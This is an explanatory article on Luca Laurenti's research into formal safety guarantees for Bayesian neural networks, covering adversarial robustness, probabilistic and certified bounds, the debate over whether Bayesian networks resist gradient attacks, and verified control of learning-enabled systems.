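# Luca Laurenti on what formal verification can assure for learning-enabled systems

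## What does Laurenti want verification to deliver, and why does he favour Bayesian networks?

Luca Laurenti (born 1989) is an Italian computer scientist who works on mathematical safety guarantees for systems that learn from data. He took his doctorate at Oxford and is an assistant professor at TU Delft in the Netherlands, where, according to TU Delft's *Dr. L. (Luca) Laurenti*, he co-directs an AI lab called HERALD. In July 2025 the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry (AI4I) in Turin appointed him head of its new lab on Robust and Intelligent Autonomous Systems (RIAS), and he kept his Delft post. Much of his work is in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement rather than testing it on examples.

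### Networks, attacks and proofs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's results and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training adjusts the weights until the loss, a measure of error, is small on a set of examples. Engineers call such a network a black box because nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it is very hard to work out from the weights.

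These networks have a well-known vulnerability to adversarial examples. Someone can take a picture that the network classifies correctly, change each pixel by an amount a person would hardly notice, and get a different answer. To find such an example, an attacker searches within a distance ε of the original for the input with the highest loss. Most attackers use the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each pixel changes. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same thing in many smaller steps and is much harder to withstand.

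Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out. A picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could only go up or down by ε, a single picture would have 2^784 variants. TU Graz's *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) justifies verification on the grounds that tests offer no guarantee about all possible inputs. A verifier covers a whole set of inputs at once. The specification for a network consists of a set T of inputs and a safe set S of outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that every input in T gives an output in S. For a handwritten 7, T could be every picture within ε of it and S every output that still ranks "7" first.

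A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. Its designer starts with a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing any data. Bayes' theorem gives the updated distribution, called the posterior, by multiplying the prior probability of each setting of the weights by how well that setting explains the data, then rescaling. The BNN makes a prediction by averaging the outputs of a number of networks drawn from the posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples that approach the true posterior if it runs long enough, but it requires a lot of computation. Variational inference requires less, but it only approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution.

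### What Laurenti has said he wants

Laurenti states his purpose most clearly in the abstract of a 2023 grant from the Dutch Research Council (NWO), which TU Delft printed in *NWO ENW-M grant for Luca Laurenti*. He writes that deep learning is fragile and a black box, and that these faults matter in applications such as self-driving cars, where an error can kill. He proposes "a shift towards Bayesian deep learning" to build systems with strong correctness guarantees. If the project succeeds, he writes, it will enable AI techniques that are "provably safe and beneficial".

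A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but whether meeting it does anyone any good depends on who wrote the specification and what they left out. The abstract does not define "beneficial". The promise about opacity also needs careful reading, because a BNN's internal workings are no easier to understand than an ordinary network's. Verification can instead prove properties of the network's behaviour that hold even if nobody understands its weights.

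The abstract of a seminar he gave in Belgium is more modest. In *Safety of stochastic systems*, Laurenti (2024) presents two ways to bound the safety of systems whose next state depends partly on chance, including those with "neural networks in the loop". He ends with the hope that newer mathematics could "finally provide scalable safety guarantees", which suggests that existing methods did not yet scale well. His current biography, in AI4I's *RDE Labs*, states the same aim more broadly, as autonomous systems that learn from data and are "provably safe, robust, and reliable" in uncertain and possibly hostile environments. AI4I's announcement of his appointment lists autonomous driving, robotics and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) as the intended uses.

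Searches in English and Italian turned up institutional pages of this kind but no interview or statement by Laurenti on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), advanced AI or regulation. The searches did not cover the signature lists of open letters. The lack of statements is not evidence of his opinions, and neither is the work of the people around him. The HERALD publications that TU Delft lists include a paper on aligning AI with human norms and another on meaningful human control, but colleagues wrote both without him.

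### Why Bayesian?

Ordinary networks can be verified too, and a whole field does so, so the case for BNNs depends on what they add. The HERALD lab explains this in TU Delft's *Projects*, in an unsigned text that reflects the lab's view more than Laurenti's own. A Bayesian approach represents uncertainty as probability, and the tools of probability theory can then "formally propagate uncertainty through machine learning models".

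Suppose a car's vision network has been trained on very few pictures taken at night. Many different settings of its weights will fit the training data about equally well but disagree about night scenes. Ordinary training produces only one of these settings and keeps no record of the disagreement. A verifier can prove properties of that one network, but the proof doesn't show how strongly the data supported that choice of weights. A posterior keeps the alternatives, each with its probability. The rules of probability then give a distribution over the network's outputs, and from that a distribution over where the car may be a second later.

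This changes what one can ask a verifier to prove. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues study the probability that a network drawn from the posterior maps every point of T into S, a quantity now called probabilistic robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Wicker, Patane, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), also considers decision robustness, which concerns the BNN's final, averaged decision. Neither has an exact formula, so the aim is to compute bounds that provably hold. The drawback is that the probabilities are only as good as the prior and approximate posterior used to compute them, a concern that ordinary networks do not raise in this form.

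### Are Bayesian networks harder to fool?

Laurenti and his co-authors have also made the stronger claim that BNNs inherently resist certain attacks. If that were true in general, it would be a second reason to prefer them, and perhaps a reason to worry less about verification.

The argument first appeared in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020). Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Nearly all 784-pixel images, for example, look like static, and the ones that look like digits form something like a thin sheet inside that space. If a network has trained perfectly, its loss is zero everywhere on this sheet, so moving along the sheet cannot raise the loss. Any slope that an attacker could exploit must therefore point off the sheet, into regions with no training data.

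The network's behaviour off the sheet is arbitrary. Carbone and colleagues show that for any perfectly trained network whose loss slopes upward in some direction off the sheet, another network agrees with it on all the data but has a loss that slopes the opposite way. If the prior favours neither, both get the same weight in the posterior and their slopes cancel. An attacker who averages the gradient over the posterior therefore gets zero and has no direction to follow, even though each individual network may be easy to fool.

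This argument is incomplete because cancellation requires the two groups to have equal overall probability, and showing that every network has an opposite does not establish that. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024), by the same six people, describes the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and proves it by another route. As a BNN's layers grow infinitely wide, it becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that is much easier to analyse. The average prediction of a Gaussian process at a point x is a weighted sum of similarity scores between x and each training point x_i. In the simplest case, each score depends only on the dot product x·x_i, so if x moves slightly in a direction v, the score changes in proportion to v·x_i. When all the data lie in a flat subspace and v is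 at right angles to it, v·x_i is zero for every training point, so neither the scores nor the average prediction change.

The proof holds only under severe conditions. The network must be infinitely wide, and the average must run over the true posterior, which nobody can compute. Removing the slope along the data as well requires zero loss on all possible data, which in practice means unlimited training examples and perfect training. The data must also lie in a flat subspace, which is hard to believe for images, because any blend of a 3 and an 8 would have to count as a possible data point. Bortolussi and colleagues think it reasonable to expect approximate cancellation when the data lie on a curved surface, because for many kinds of Gaussian process only nearby training points influence a prediction, but they do not prove it. They also say that the guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks.

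Their experimental results were in the predicted direction. On a toy problem with data along a line in the plane, the average slope off the line was 0.013 for a BNN with 512 neurons trained by HMC, against 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same size. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, PGD failed on 86% of test images for an HMC-trained BNN, 51% for one trained by variational inference and 33% for an ordinary network. The BNNs also did better against ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries.

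Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, went through the public code behind these two papers and found mistakes in how it carried out the attacks. The code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks, when the stronger attack takes the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. Very large numbers inside the networks overflowed and set the gradient to zero for many images, so the attacker was working blind for reasons that had nothing to do with Bayesian averaging. The code also applied the softmax function, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, twice. Once Feng and colleagues had fixed all this, accuracy under PGD for the HMC-trained network fell from a reported 97% to about 2%, and for the network trained by variational inference from 94% to under 0.1%. (The 97% is higher than anything in the final text of Bortolussi and colleagues, so the correction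 does not map exactly onto the figures above.)

They then trained their own BNNs with four inference methods on three image datasets. Under PGD on MNIST, with the larger ε of 0.3 that is standard for that dataset, a convolutional BNN trained by HMC kept 0.6% accuracy and an ordinary network of the same design kept 1.1%. Random guessing would score 10%. The size of ε could in principle explain part of the gap between the two groups' findings, but Feng and colleagues also saw no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks at smaller values.

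One reason to use a BNN is that, if its uncertainty estimates are reliable, a user could reject the inputs on which uncertainty is high. Feng and colleagues also tested this, using an attack that first makes the network misclassify an image and then makes it confident in the wrong answer. They mixed the attacked images with an equal number of clean ones. On their scale, a perfect detector scores 87.5, random rejection 50 and the worst possible detector 12.5. On MNIST, three of the four methods scored between 17 and 28. HMC scored 60, which is better than chance and better than the paper's summary of complete failure suggests, but it dropped to 41 on the harder Fashion-MNIST.

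Feng and colleagues dispute that the theorem describes networks anyone can build, though not the theorem itself. Their evidence on this point is much stronger than the other side's, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that input, while a failed attack may only mean that the attacker made a mistake. That seems to have happened here.

Even if the optimists were right and the cancellation carried over to real networks, the theorem would give no figure for a network with 512 neurons and an approximate posterior. It also describes the slope only at the data themselves, whereas a specification covers every point within ε of them. A function can be flat at one point and drop sharply a short distance away, and in the toy problem the slopes do reappear off the line. Establishing that a particular picture is safe from every change of size up to ε would still require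 checking the whole set T. If Feng and colleagues are right, the need for that check is even clearer, because the networks are fragile and only a proof can establish at which inputs and for which ε they are robust.

Laurenti and his co-authors had drawn much the same conclusion about detectors. Bortolussi and colleagues write that researchers turned to formal verification for BNNs because attackers had easily fooled earlier schemes that flagged adversarial inputs by their uncertainty. A verifier computes what the posterior implies for all of T, including the inputs an attacker would pick, instead of relying on the network's confidence at a single input. Verification cannot make a fragile network robust, though, and Feng and colleagues point out that the certified guarantees in the literature apply only to much smaller perturbations than those in standard attack tests.

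## What does a probabilistic guarantee promise, and how is it computed?

The smallest possible Bayesian neural network has a single weight w and computes f_w(x) = wx. Suppose the posterior over w is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, the input can lie anywhere in T = [0.9, 1.1], and the safe outputs are S = [0.5, 1.5]. Only some values of w keep the output in S for every input in T. If w is 1.4, an input of 1 gives a safe output of 1.4, but an input of 1.1 gives 1.54, so that network fails.

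Probabilistic robustness is the total posterior probability of the weights that pass:

P_safe(T, S) = Prob( f_w(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T ), with w drawn from the posterior.

For positive w, the outputs run from 0.9w to 1.1w. A weight passes if 0.9w is at least 0.5 and 1.1w is at most 1.5, which means w lies between 0.556 and 1.364. P_safe is the probability of that range under the normal distribution, which is about 0.952.

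Because "for all" is inside the probability, the property is worst-case over inputs and probabilistic only over weights. A network with one bad input in T counts as unsafe, however rare that input is, and the definition assumes nothing about which inputs are likely. A value of 0.952 therefore means that the posterior gives probability 0.952 to networks that have no failure anywhere in T. It does not mean that the system handles 95.2% of inputs correctly, or that it will fail about one time in twenty. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019), which Laurenti co-wrote, explains that an average over inputs would be a poor substitute because adversarial examples often fill a negligible part of the input space, so a network can do very well on average and still have many of them.

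It is easier to fix one input and find the share of networks that get it right. In the example, this share is lowest at x = 1.1, where it is 0.962. Wicker and colleagues prove that P_safe can never be higher than the lowest such share. It is usually lower because different networks fail at different inputs. A network with a weight of 0.5, for example, passes at x = 1.1, where its output is 0.55, but fails at x = 0.9, where its output is 0.45.

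### The averaged decision

Decision robustness is a yes-or-no property that holds if the BNN's averaged output stays in S for every input in T. In the example, the average weight is 1, so the averaged output equals x and never leaves [0.9, 1.1]. The decision is therefore robust, even though almost 5% of the individual networks fail.

Conversely, a BNN can decide wrongly even when most of its networks are right. Imagine a classifier with two classes in which 60% of the networks give the right class a probability of 0.51 and the other 40% give it 0.01. The average probability of the right class is only 0.31, because the majority is barely confident and the minority is very confident. Wicker and colleagues prove an inequality that rules this out when the safe networks are confident enough. If 80% of the networks give a class a probability above 0.9 throughout T, its average probability must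 be at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 throughout T, so the BNN chooses that class.

Which property to verify depends on the purpose. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* recommends decision robustness for showing that predictions are correct, since users act on the averaged decision. It recommends probabilistic robustness for studying uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data. For an input unlike anything in the training set, a low P_safe for every class would prove that the sampled networks do not agree on an answer. Probabilistic robustness also requires somebody to choose a threshold for P_safe, which the theory does not provide. The paper's experiments use 0.98 for aircraft and 0.7 for concrete and power plants.

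### Estimating the probability from samples

With one weight, the safe range follows from two lines of algebra. With a million weights nobody can write down the safe set, and even checking whether a single network is safe is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Cardelli and colleagues get around the first difficulty by sampling. Any one draw from the posterior is an ordinary network, which existing verifiers can handle. So they draw a network, run a verifier on it over the whole of T, record a yes or a no, and repeat. The share of yeses estimates P_safe. (They actually count failures, which comes to the same thing.)

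This is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin, and statisticians know how many tosses that takes. The user chooses an error θ and a probability γ, and wants the estimate to miss the true value by more than θ with probability at most γ. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, says that n draws are enough if

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

Cardelli and colleagues set both θ and γ to 0.075, which requires drawing 292 networks. In the one-weight example, about 278 of them would pass, and the user could say with 92.5% confidence that P_safe is within 0.075 of the estimate.

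They also found a way to stop sampling earlier, which helps because each draw requires solving a whole verification problem. Estimating the probability of heads takes fewer tosses for a coin that nearly always lands heads than for a fair one. The Massart bounds use this fact, but they depend on the true probability, which is unknown. So after every draw, the algorithm computes a confidence interval for the probability, works out how many draws the Massart bounds would require given that interval, and stops if it already has enough. When the interval lies entirely above 0.9, at most 181 draws are necessary. Near 0.5, the Chernoff bound requires fewer draws, so the algorithm uses that instead.

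This approach is attractive mainly because the number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a posterior over four million weights requires the same 292 draws as a posterior over one. The method also works with any verifier for ordinary networks and any posterior that one can sample from.

The guarantee still depends on the verifier. The one Cardelli and colleagues chose could not handle changes to a whole image, so in tests that used it they allowed changes only to a small marked part of each digit. For a traffic-sign network with about 4.3 million parameters, they used gradient attacks instead of proofs and counted a sampled network as robust if the attack failed. The statistics remain valid, but they describe the probability of withstanding one particular attack, which may be much higher than the probability of being safe.

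### Is a confidence level good enough?

Later papers by an overlapping group, again including Laurenti, question whether statistical guarantees are enough. Wicker and colleagues object that statistical methods cannot certify the values they compute. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* says that such bounds "may not be sufficient in safety-critical contexts", which need worst-case guarantees over the full behaviour of the BNN. The bounds computed in that paper hold with probability 1.

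The formula gives some idea of how serious the objection is. The number of draws grows slowly as the required confidence rises, because γ appears only inside a logarithm. Cutting the chance of a bad estimate from 7.5% to one in a billion raises the number of draws from 292 to 1,904. Greater precision requires many more draws, because θ is squared. An error of 0.01 at 99% confidence takes about 26,500 draws, each with its own verification. Bad estimates also add up over many specifications, so an engineer who checks a million input sets at γ = 0.075 could expect up to 75,000 of them, without knowing which ones they are.

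So the objection is strong for someone who needs a very precise figure or a great many figures. It seems weaker for a single specification, because a one-in-a-billion chance of a bad estimate is tiny beside the 5% of networks that fail in the example, and a certified bound doesn't reduce that 5%. Both kinds of bound still depend on the posterior being right.

### Boxes in the space of weights

The certified method of Wicker and colleagues relies on the fact, used in the one-weight example, that P_safe equals the posterior probability of the set of safe weights. Finding the whole set is infeasible for a real network, but if we can prove that a region contains only safe weights, the posterior probability of that region is a lower bound on P_safe.

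The regions are boxes, meaning that each weight gets its own interval. The algorithm goes as follows.

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Put a box around it, extending each weight up and down by a chosen multiple of that weight's spread.
3. Compute a range that provably contains every output that any weights in the box can give for any input in T.
4. Keep the box if the whole range lies in S, and otherwise discard it.
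5. Repeat, then add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes kept, provided that they do not overlap.

The algorithm uses random samples only to choose where to look for safe boxes, so its answer needs no confidence level. An unlucky run finds few safe boxes and returns a low bound, but the bound is still true. The statistical method uses the samples as evidence, so an unlucky run can give a false answer.

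In the one-weight example, suppose the first draw is w = 1 and the box is [0.7, 1.3]. The outputs run from 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43. That is inside S, so the algorithm keeps the box and has certified 0.866, the probability that a normal variable lies within 1.5 standard deviations of its mean. The box [0.56, 0.7] gives outputs from 0.504 to 0.77, and [1.3, 1.36] gives outputs from 1.17 to 1.496. Both pass, and they add 0.053 and 0.031, which brings the certified total to about 0.950. The true value is 0.952, and smaller boxes near the edges would recover most of the rest. (These boxes are hand-picked so that they fit together. Random draws would cover the same ground less neatly.)

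A badly placed box can make the algorithm discard safe weights. For example, the box [0.4, 0.8] fails because w = 0.4 can give an output of 0.36, so the algorithm discards the whole box, including the safe weights from 0.556 to 0.8. Large boxes cover more probability when they pass but are more likely to fail.

For a variational posterior that treats the weights as independent normal variables, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals. Random boxes may overlap, and adding their probabilities would then count some weights twice. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* therefore subtracts the probability of every pairwise overlap, which is easy to compute because the overlap of two boxes is also a box. If three boxes share some weights, this subtracts too much, so the bound is lower but still valid.

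HMC yields a finite list of weight vectors, so each box is a single point. The algorithm checks each network on the list and adds up the probabilities of those that pass. It doesn't have to account for overlaps, but the certificate covers only the networks on the list.

### Pushing a box through the layers

Step 3 is the hard one. Both the weights and the inputs vary, so every layer contains products of two unknown quantities.

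Interval bound propagation is the simpler way to handle them. If a weight and the number it multiplies each lie in an interval, their smallest and largest products occur at endpoints of those intervals, so the verifier only has to check four combinations. It adds up the smallest products to get the lower end of the next layer's range and the largest to get the upper end. It then applies the layer's nonlinear function to both ends, which is valid because the functions in common use never decrease, and moves on to the next layer.

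The resulting range always contains the true outputs, but it can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons both output x and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but for x in [0.9, 1.1], interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 0.2] because it treats the two copies of x as independent. Errors like this build up from layer to layer.

Linear bound propagation reduces the problem by bounding each neuron between two linear functions of the input and the weights, so that the two copies of x would cancel. Products of unknowns are not linear, but a small trick gets round that. If a weight W is at least W_L and the number z it multiplies is at least z_L, then (W − W_L)(z − z_L) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

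Wz ≥ W_L·z + z_L·W − W_L·z_L,

and the right-hand side contains no product of W and z. A similar inequality bounds the product from above. The linear method usually gives tighter results but takes longer, about five times as long in the aircraft tests of Wicker and colleagues.

### Bounds from above

If the algorithm certifies a lower bound of only 0.3, most of the networks may be unsafe, or most may be safe but not covered by the boxes. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* therefore also computes an upper bound by finding boxes that contain only unsafe weights.

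An upper bound on P_safe is easier to compute in one respect, because a single bad input is enough to make a network unsafe. The algorithm draws a weight vector and attacks that network with FGSM or PGD to find an input in T that is likely to give an unsafe output. It then holds that input fixed and propagates the box of weights around the vector through the layers. If every output falls outside S, the whole box is unsafe. P_safe is at most 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes.

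In the one-weight example, weights in the box [1.37, 2] give outputs from 1.507 to 2.2 at x = 1.1, and weights in [0, 0.55] give outputs from 0 to 0.495 at x = 0.9. Both boxes are wholly unsafe, with probabilities of about 0.032 and 0.012, so P_safe is at most 0.956. Together with the lower bound, this proves that P_safe is between 0.950 and 0.956.

The upper bound is correct even if the attack is weak. With x = 1, for example, the box [1.37, 2] would give some outputs below 1.5, so the algorithm could not count it and the bound would be higher.

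Computing decision robustness takes only a small change to the algorithm. It keeps every box, safe or not, finds the worst output in each, and averages these outputs according to the boxes' probabilities. For weights that no box covers, it assumes the worst possible value. If the boxes cover 95% of the posterior and the right class has probability at least 0.8 in each, the average is at least 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.76. This works for class probabilities because they cannot fall below 0. If an output had no lower limit, the last term would be unbounded.

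### How large should the boxes be?

The harshest criticism of the original algorithm comes from outside the group. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out that the probability contained in a box of fixed relative size shrinks exponentially as the number of weights grows. An interval of three standard deviations on either side of the mean holds about 99.7% of a normal distribution, but a box built from a thousand such intervals holds less than 8% (0.997 to the power of 1,000). The box can certify no more than that, even if every weight in it is safe. Adding more boxes of the same size does not solve the problem, because the number required also grows exponentially.

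Wider boxes help a surprising amount. At four standard deviations, the same calculation for a thousand weights gives about 94%. But the verifier must then prove a much larger box safe, and the largest box it can prove safe differs from one input to the next. Batten and colleagues therefore start with a small box and enlarge it until the proof fails. A second version uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights to stretch the box further in directions that should not endanger the specification. Batten and colleagues prove that, with the same sampled weights, neither version can do worse than boxes of the fixed starting size. In tests that allowed each method the same number of bound calculations, the average certified probability for one MNIST network rose from 26% to 58%.

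They also noticed that the networks from the 2020 study have very narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of around 0.00001. Networks drawn from such a posterior are nearly identical, so certifying them is closer to verifying an ordinary network than the word "Bayesian" suggests. They found an error in the 2020 paper's public code that affected the computed value of P_safe, and corrected it before making their comparisons. The error does not affect the theorem, but a certified number also depends on the code that computes it, which nobody had verified.

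### Sound but not complete

Logicians call a method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. The box algorithm is sound but not complete. It will never certify 0.96 in the one-weight example, because the true value is 0.952. But in a larger network it may fail to certify weights that are safe.

More samples do not always fix this. They would in the one-weight example, because the only product in the network has exact bounds. In a deep network, the last layer's computed range can be too wide even if the box has shrunk to a single weight vector, because the input still varies over the whole of T. A safe network whose computed range extends slightly outside S will fail the check every time the algorithm draws it. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* therefore does not guarantee that its bounds approach the true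 value as the number of samples grows. Splitting the problem into smaller pieces would tighten the bounds but sharply increase computing time. Without splitting, a user who gets a lower bound of 0.3 and an upper bound of 0.9 knows that the true value lies between them, but cannot tell how much of the gap more computation would close.

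## What is guaranteed when a learned model is used to control a system?

A specification for a single prediction fixes the input set T in advance, but a controller that plans with a learned model cannot do this. Suppose a BNN has learned to predict a small vehicle's position and velocity a moment later from its current position, velocity and applied force. To plan fifty steps ahead, the controller feeds each prediction back in as the next input. The first input is a known point, but the networks in the posterior give different predictions, so the second input is a distribution. That distribution cannot be written down exactly, and the BNN has to take a distribution as input at each of the remaining forty-nine steps.

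One-step guarantees also weaken quickly when predictions are chained. If each prediction is accurate to within 1 cm with probability 0.99, then without further assumptions one can conclude only that fifty predictions in a row are all this accurate with probability at least 0.5. Even if all fifty are, errors of just under 1 cm could add up to half a metre. By then the vehicle may have left T, and the certificate does not apply outside T. An engineer therefore needs a bound on the reach-avoid probability, which covers the whole journey.

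### Working backwards from the goal

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, get round the problem of uncertain inputs by starting at the end. Let V_k(x) be the probability of reaching the goal safely from state x at step k, and let N be the last step. V_N(x) is 1 if x is in the goal and 0 otherwise. At earlier steps, V_k(x) is still 1 in the goal and 0 in an unsafe state. Everywhere else,

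V_k(x) = the average of V_{k+1}(x′) over the next states x′ that the model predicts from x.

Each calculation starts from a fixed state x, so the BNN never has to take a distribution as its input.

For example, a robot might be far from its goal, near it, at it, or in a ditch. From far away, one step takes it near with probability 0.9, leaves it far with probability 0.05, and puts it in the ditch with probability 0.05. From near, one step takes it to the goal with probability 0.9, leaves it near with probability 0.08, and puts it in the ditch with probability 0.02. With one step left, its chance of reaching the goal is 0.9 from near and 0 from far. With two steps left, it is 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.972 from near and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from far. With three steps left, the chance from far is 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.05 × 0.81, or about 0.915.

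A real vehicle has infinitely many states, and the average over a BNN's predictions has no formula. Wicker and colleagues therefore divide the states into small cells and compute a number K_k for each cell that is at most V_k everywhere in the cell. At the last step, K is 1 for goal cells and 0 for the rest. The algorithm then computes K for every other safe cell at each earlier step as follows.

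1. Choose a target value v, using the best K among nearby cells at the next step.
2. Draw boxes of weights as in the weight-box algorithm, and find each one's range of predicted next states from the cell, plus a margin for noise.
3. Keep the box if every cell that this range touches has a K of at least v.
4. Set K to v times the posterior probability of the boxes kept, times the probability that the noise stays within the margin.

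K is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.84, if v is 0.9, the boxes hold 95% of the posterior, and the noise stays within its margin 98% of the time. The calculation counts all weights outside the boxes and all noise values outside the margin as failures, although many of them would lead to the goal.

This caution compounds with each step. In the paper's experiments, the margin covers 99% of the noise in each dimension, and the vehicle's state has four dimensions, so every step multiplies the bound by at most 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. A state that needs twenty steps to reach the goal therefore cannot have a bound above 0.45, even with no uncertainty in the BNN. A wider margin would lose less probability to noise but make the ranges in step 2 larger.

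The same backward pass can choose actions. Suppose the robot could also jump from far away, landing in the goal with probability 0.7 and in the ditch with probability 0.3. With one step left, it should jump, because walking cannot get it there in time. With three steps left, it should walk, because walking succeeds with probability about 0.92. Wicker and colleagues try 100 possible forces in each cell and keep the one with the highest certified bound. The resulting policy, the rule that assigns an action to each state, may not have the highest true probability of success, but its bound is still valid.

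Their hardest benchmark, Zigzag, is a simulated vehicle that must get past five interleaved triangles. They trained a BNN with one hidden layer of 50 neurons by HMC, on data the vehicle collected as it moved. They then compared a policy from the backward pass with one from ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded progress towards the goal and penalised closeness to obstacles.

| | Policy from reinforcement learning | Policy from the backward pass |
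|---|---|---|
| Share of simulated runs that reached the goal safely | 0.815 | 1.00 |
| Average certified lower bound over all cells | 0.189 | 0.710 |
| Share of cells with a bound above zero | 0.193 | 0.910 |

A lower bound of 0.189 does not prove that the first policy is dangerous. The gap between 0.189 and 0.815 also does not measure how loose the bound is, because 0.189 is an average over cells and 0.815 is a share of runs. The increase to 0.710 shows that a policy can be much easier to certify if its designer aims for that from the start. The policy designed this way also performed better in simulation. Wicker and colleagues think this is because the reinforcement learner weighed the penalty for driving through an obstacle against other penalties, while the backward pass counted driving through one as failure. Certifying a policy over fifty steps took about six hours on 90 logical processor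 cores, and choosing one took about eight.

### Braking when the networks disagree

This method cannot handle a car that steers by camera, because there are far too many possible images to divide into cells. Michelmore, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2019) settled for statistical bounds in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. They used the driving simulator CARLA and a single BNN that turned each camera image into a steering angle.

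In their example of how averaging can go wrong, half of the networks would steer left around an obstacle in the road and half would steer right, so the average decision is to drive straight into it. They therefore measure what share of the sampled networks would steer close to the chosen angle. If the share falls below 0.7, the car slows down and alerts the operator. If it falls below 0.6, the car brakes and hands over control. With an obstacle in unfamiliar conditions, this raised the probability of a safe run from 0.00 to 0.90, with an error margin of 0.05. In familiar conditions, the car was safe in every run and never asked the operator to take over.

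This is a large improvement, but Michelmore and colleagues chose the thresholds after watching how uncertainty rose as the car approached an obstacle, so the 0.90 is better evidence about that kind of hazard than about others. The simulations also didn't include an attacker. Feng and colleagues' attacks made BNN image classifiers confident in wrong answers, which suggests that someone who could alter the camera image might keep the brakes from engaging.

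In a second test, the car had to take the first exit of a roundabout in several kinds of weather, although all the training data came from clear days at noon. Its probability of staying within the safety boundaries was 0.91 with variational inference and 0.766 with HMC, because HMC's wider spread of steering angles took the car out of bounds more often. A third method, Monte Carlo dropout, approximates a posterior by randomly switching off parts of the network. It was perfect in the training weather, but its overall probability fell to 0.58 when the tests included rain. These figures again come from the Chernoff bound, applied to simulated drives instead of sampled networks, so the guarantee covers CARLA's roads and the mix of weather in the tests.

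### Barrier functions and finite abstractions

The two methods in Laurenti's 2024 seminar, stochastic barrier functions and finite abstractions, are more general.

A stochastic barrier function B assigns a danger score to every state. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Suppose it is at most η in every state where the system may start and, from any safe state, rises by at most β per step on average. After N steps the average score is then at most η + βN. If the system stops as soon as it enters an unsafe state, every failed run ends with a score of at least 1, so the probability of failure cannot be higher than the average score. Hence

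probability of staying safe for N steps ≥ 1 − η − βN.

With η = 0.01, β = 0.002 and N = 20, the bound is 1 − 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.95. Computing it doesn't require simulating the system or following a distribution through time. However, the bound falls by β at every step, so in this example it reaches zero after 495 steps, whether or not the system is still safe.

Finding a good B is the hard part. If the system's equations are polynomials, B can be a polynomial too, and standard optimisation software can often find one. Some researchers instead train a neural network as B, but they must then prove that it meets the conditions.

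A finite abstraction divides the safe states into cells, as in the reach-avoid algorithm, and replaces the system with a model that jumps between them. The chance of a jump depends on where in the cell the system is, so the model records a range of probabilities for each jump. For example, the chance of becoming unsafe in one step from some cell might be between 0.01 and 0.03, of moving to a cell near the edge between 0.10 and 0.20, and of moving to the centre between 0.75 and 0.90. The verifier uses the worst combination that adds up to 1, which is 0.03, 0.20 and 0.77. If the later risk of failure is 0.1 from the edge and 0.01 from the centre, the total risk is at most 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.0077, or about 0.058. This bound may be pessimistic, because there may be no point in the cell with all three probabilities. Smaller cells have narrower ranges, which makes the bound less pessimistic.

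Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, prove that barrier functions and abstractions both approximate the same backward recursion. It is the recursion described above, but it computes the probability of failure, or risk, instead of the probability of success. The risk at the last step is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in safe ones, and the risk at a safe state one step earlier is the average risk of the states that may follow. A barrier function replaces the final zeros and ones with larger numbers, then adds β at each step instead of computing an average. An abstraction keeps the zeros and ones but gives every state in a cell the risk of the worst state in that cell. Both methods can only overestimate the risk, so both give valid bounds on safety.

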